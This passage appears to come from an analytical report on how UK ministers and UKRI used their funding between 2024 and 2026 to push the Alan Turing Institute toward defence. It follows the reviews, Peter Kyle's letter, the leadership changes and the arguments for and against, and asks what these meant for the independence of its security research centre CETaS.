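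The 2026 assurance paper criticised the Ministry of Defence more bluntly, and its stated support came from a university. Yet its harshest criticism came from public-sector interviewees, and two of its authors also worked on the Turing's defence policy research. The centre's 2022 paper on open-source intelligence also criticised the government. CETaS can evidently publish criticism of the bodies it works with, at least when many officials already agree with it.

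Nothing in the 2024 report indicates that a sponsor changed a finding. The researchers may have favoured AI because their evidence supported it, and Babuta had argued for controlled adoption since 2020. Those who commented on a draft included David Omand, a former director of GCHQ, and four people identified only by first name. If some of them worked for the sponsors, they could have been checking for secrets, correcting errors or asking for changes to the argument. The terms of the commission would show whether CETaS had the right to publish over a sponsor's objection.

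## How government used its funding to redirect the institute

Between 2024 and 2026, public funders used their money to change the priorities of the whole Alan Turing Institute. EPSRC first attached conditions to the core grant, mostly about management, and ministers later pressed the institute to focus on defence. CETaS, which already worked on defence, continued while most of the institute's projects ended, but there is no public evidence that its budget grew.

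### The 2024 review and its conditions

The panel that reviewed the institute for EPSRC finished its report in December 2023, and EPSRC published it the following spring. The panel supported another five years of core funding, at least £15 million a year, on four conditions. The institute had until March 2024 to explain what its new strategy would achieve, plan how to carry it out, and produce a five-year financial plan, and until December 2024 to reform its governance.

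The strategy, The Alan Turing Institute's *Turing 2.0* (2023), organised research around three "grand challenges": defence and national security, environment and sustainability, and health. The panel liked the tighter focus but could not tell which existing work would stop, so it required the institute to list the activities it would discontinue or repurpose. This condition suggested that projects would close well before ministers asked the institute to turn to defence, and it did not favour defence over the other two subjects.

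UKRI's auditors, working alongside the panel, found that staff had not filled in timesheets consistently. The institute could not show that the staff costs it charged to some UKRI projects matched the hours worked. Until the institute fixed this, UKRI would examine the institute's final spending statements more closely before making the last payment on a grant.

EPSRC could release money from the core grant before the institute met the grant's conditions, as long as the institute had a clear timetable for meeting them. The chancellor had promised the £100 million by the time UKRI announced the findings in *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*.

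The review panel cited CETaS's "evidence-based outputs" as an example of internationally leading research. But none of the conditions or recommendations concerned the centre, and the praise came with no dedicated funding. The panel also wanted a national institute to be free of "corporate or other vested interests", and noted a possible tension between defence partnerships and responsible innovation.

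### Staff unrest and project closures

At the end of 2024, 93 members of staff signed a letter saying they lacked confidence in the institute's leadership. The chief executive, Jean Innes, continued to narrow the institute's work. In March 2025 she told the Financial Times that she wanted it to concentrate on a few problems where it could make a practical difference. In April the chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said the institute would take forward just 22 of its 104 projects. BBC News' *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* describes the letter and both interviews.

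By October 2025 the institute had closed, completed or spun out 78 projects. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* attributed this to a letter that Kyle, the technology secretary, sent in July. Girolami had announced a slightly deeper cut three months before the letter, so it cannot have started the process, but it may have influenced which projects survived.

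The figure of 78 also includes projects that had finished, so it overstates how much work the institute cut short. CETaS survived, but it is unknown whether any of its studies were among the 78.

### Peter Kyle's letter

Kyle wrote to Doug Gurr, the institute's chair, that the institute should "prioritise its defence, national security and sovereign capabilities". He wanted an executive team with the right background to lead the change and the institute's other work "reoriented" to support it. Defence had been one of three subjects under Turing 2.0, and Kyle was asking for it to come first.

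Villegas (2025) reported in *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* that Kyle promised to keep the institute's research funding from defence and national security at its current level for three years. He also promised that the government would place more security staff in the institute and supply new research problems. Kyle wrote that the institute should continue to receive what it needed to deliver Turing 2.0, but that the government might review its longer-term funding as early as 2026. BBC News reported that further investment would depend on the institute delivering his vision.

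Kyle had less control over the core grant than this suggests. Alex Chalmers, an editor at the magazine Works in Progress, explained in UnHerd (2025) that ministers do not choose the institute's chair or chief executive and, under a 2017 law, cannot interfere in UKRI's funding decisions once they have approved its strategy. Security money is different, because the agencies and the Ministry of Defence decide for themselves how much research to buy.

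The three-year promise therefore covered the money most likely to support CETaS. But the promise was to keep the institute's funding at its "current level", and inflation would erode the value of that funding if the phrase meant a fixed cash sum. The warning about the core grant also affected CETaS, because that grant pays for the offices and services it shares with the rest of the institute.

The extra staff and new research problems could matter more to the centre than the money, because they would give the security agencies a larger part in its daily work and in choosing what it studies. There is no public record of how many extra staff arrived or whether any joined CETaS.

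The government may have had another reason to emphasise security. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, had just committed the UK to raising defence and security spending to 5% of national income by 2035. Downing Street did not say directly whether money for the Turing would count towards the target, but said that the security part would include investments in "the overall resilience of our society".

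### The institute's reply and its change of leadership

On 14 August Chalmers wrote that Innes and Gurr had told staff they had no plans to change the institute's focus. The next day Innes and Gurr published a reply to Kyle that promised to "step up" the institute's defence work and build closer ties with the defence and security communities "at executive and board level", as Times Higher Education reported in *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). But work on the environment and health would continue where it supported the government's missions and the interests of private and philanthropic funders.

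Employees had alleged that Kyle threatened to withdraw funding. The published extracts from his letter are milder, but the institute depended so heavily on public money that it had good reason to take the warning seriously.

Whistleblowers also complained to the Charity Commission that summer. They accused the institute's leaders of misusing public funds and failing to deliver its mission, and described a "toxic internal culture". AcademicJobs' *Alan Turing Institute underperformance review significant changes ordered* reports that the commission closed the case in March 2026 after giving the institute regulatory advice. Such advice tells trustees how to meet their duties and does not in itself establish that anyone misused money. The article is a weak source because it also reports that about a quarter of the projects closed or moved elsewhere, when the share was closer to three quarters.

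Innes announced her resignation on 4 September 2025. Kyle and many of her staff had asked for new leadership, but Innes said she was leaving because her work on the new strategy was concluding. Nothing published shows how much each of these contributed to her decision.

Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in that month's cabinet reshuffle, but the policy continued. On 18 September the science minister, Lord Vallance, told Parliament that the institute needed to take "further steps" away from a broad portfolio. He said the government was working closely with UKRI and the institute to deliver Kyle's vision (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025).

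At a staff meeting after Innes resigned, senior managers allegedly said that ministers were not interested in digital society or policy, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025). This was the most worrying report for CETaS because most of what it produces is policy research, even though it works on a subject that ministers wanted.

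### The October programme and Crawford's advice

The programme the institute launched in October 2025 eased that worry somewhat. It kept the three subjects of Turing 2.0 and added a mission to protect critical infrastructure, such as energy and transport, from cyber-attacks. The institute also planned to deepen its security partnerships in AI security, protective sensing and strategic threat assessment. Computer Weekly listed CETaS and the two technical defence centres as existing work in this area. Strategic threat assessment is close to CETaS's work, but the programme came with no published budget for the centre.

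The cyber mission prompted a parliamentary question to DSIT about how the government would protect the institute's other AI research. Baroness Lloyd answered in November that the reforms would build on the institute's existing strengths, according to Parallel Parliament.

The board had meanwhile commissioned Blythe Crawford, a former RAF air commodore, to advise on how the institute could support the government's ambitions for AI in defence and intelligence. Crawford had recently commanded the Air and Space Warfare Centre, according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute appoints RAF officer amid defence rebrand* (2025). His recommendations were due in November, but neither the board nor the government appears to have published them. It is therefore unclear whether he proposed a larger role for CETaS or whether the board followed his advice.

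A UK Parliament witness list describes Crawford as a director at Tiberius Aerospace, a defence company, working on a project called Generative Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Lethality. If he held that post while advising the board, his employer might have gained from more defence research. Publishing the advice would let outsiders judge whether that mattered.

### The 2026 review

In April 2026 UKRI published the results of a new midterm review in *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, a title almost identical to that of its 2024 announcement. The reviewers praised the institute's scientific excellence but concluded that its strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute deemed ‘unsatisfactory’ in review* (2026) turned this into a verdict on the whole institute, which goes further than the reviewers did. They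 recommended:

- a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core
- stronger and more transparent governance and priority-setting
- a return to external scientific advice and scrutiny
- better engagement with key stakeholders, including places for them on the board
- a framework for judging value for money, agreed with EPSRC

The 2024 panel had supported a strategy with three subjects. Two years later, the reviewers recommended a single mission that closely resembled what Kyle had requested. UKRI called the review independent, and the reviewers may have based their recommendation on the evidence. But Vallance had already told Parliament that UKRI was helping to deliver the minister's vision, so the recommendation is weak evidence that the vision had independent support.

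UKRI said it would help the institute produce a plan by September 2026, which an independent reviewer would then assess. Charlotte Deane, UKRI's AI lead, said it was prepared "to make difficult changes" in the national interest. This put pressure on the institute halfway through a five-year grant, whereas the 2024 conditions had applied mainly at the start.

By 11 May, George Williamson had left HMGCC to become the institute's chief executive. He had worked in national security engineering, the kind of background Kyle had asked for. UKRI mentioned an incoming chief executive in its April announcement, so the trustees had probably chosen him before the review came out. There is no public evidence that ministers chose him. Gurr is leaving or has left. AcademicJobs dates his resignation to 1 April, and the institute advertised for a new chair in July.

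The institute received a better verdict on 30 November. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026) reported that a midterm review had found "positive progress" on value for money, which is a weaker judgement than "satisfactory". This review may be the independent assessment that UKRI had promised, although neither UKRI nor the institute appears to have published the September plan.

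The institute still had more than one purpose in October 2026. A job advertisement that month, on The Alan Turing Institute's *Vacancy Search Results* page, listed its mission areas as environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental AI research. The list omitted health, but one advertisement does not prove that the institute had dropped it.

### Arguments for and against the change

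Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, objected to making defence research "virtually the exclusive domain" of the institute, though not to defence research itself. He called the change a perversion of the institute's original mission and thought the government was using defence as cover for wider management failures. He also argued that the country needed somebody to give "dispassionate advice" on the ethical use of AI, and that the Turing would struggle to do that after the change.

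Harin Sellahewa, a professor of computing at the University of Buckingham, told Rowsell in *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* that a narrow focus could exclude many researchers. People might then stop regarding the Turing as the national institute for AI. In a related criticism, a staff member told Times Higher Education that AI is valuable because it applies to so many national priorities.

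DSIT replied that the institute relies heavily on public funding, so it is fair for government to have some input. That justifies asking for value for money but does not explain why defence should come ahead of health. A better reason for putting defence first is that universities can do much of the health and environmental work, while few can offer security-cleared staff and a long relationship with the intelligence agencies. The 2024 panel had heard complaints that the institute duplicated university research. Part of CETaS's value to government is that it can disagree with government, and depending more on security funders could make that harder.

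Some critics of the old institute wanted even more change than Kyle did. *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (UKTN, 2025) reported that the Centre for British Progress wanted the institute "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up". Chalmers argued in UnHerd that the Turing had been slow to recognise the importance of large language models and had often been distracted by politicised debates about ethics. He thought better of its defence team, which was separate from the rest, employed people from outside universities and worked directly with the security community. Louis Mosley, the head of Palantir UK, which supplies software to the armed forces, also supported the turn to defence because he believed the country was in an AI arms race.

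Both official reviews contradict the harshest of these criticisms. The 2024 panel found strong evidence of high-quality research, including a system that had controlled a section of airspace in live trials, and praised the institute's guidance on AI ethics. The defence team's reputation is also a better reason to protect that team than to redirect everyone else's work towards defence. Chalmers himself warned that the turmoil might drive away disillusioned defence specialists, which could harm CETaS even though the reform was meant to favour its field.

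### Effects on CETaS

The accounts do not yet show whether the change brought CETaS more money. The latest accounts end in March 2025, four months before Kyle's letter, and the institute's income from government contracts was already growing by then. Even a further rise in 2025-26 would not show how much of the money went to CETaS.

CETaS was still hiring in August 2026, but some of the new jobs in its field were outside the centre, such as the policy research post at AIDA. In October, The Alan Turing Institute offered up to £115,000 for a permanent scientist in its fundamental research team to work on "sovereign language modelling". Money for defence policy or sovereign AI can therefore be spent outside CETaS.

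No published evidence connects the government's demands to a change in the centre's leadership. Its mission statement did change around the same time. A January 2026 report by Karner and colleagues still used the old version, and a new one about strengthening UK security appeared a few months later. The new wording fits the government's priorities, but the January report may have reused an old description, and nobody has said why the centre rewrote the statement.

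The change is harder to see in the centre's publications, because CETaS had studied national security since it opened. Of these publications, the 2026 roadmap for AI sovereignty most closely matches Kyle's request for "sovereign capabilities", although many other organisations were working on sovereignty by then. The January report, in which CETaS bluntly criticised AI assurance at the Ministry of Defence, is better evidence about the centre's independence. It was published six months after Kyle had told the centre's host to put defence first.
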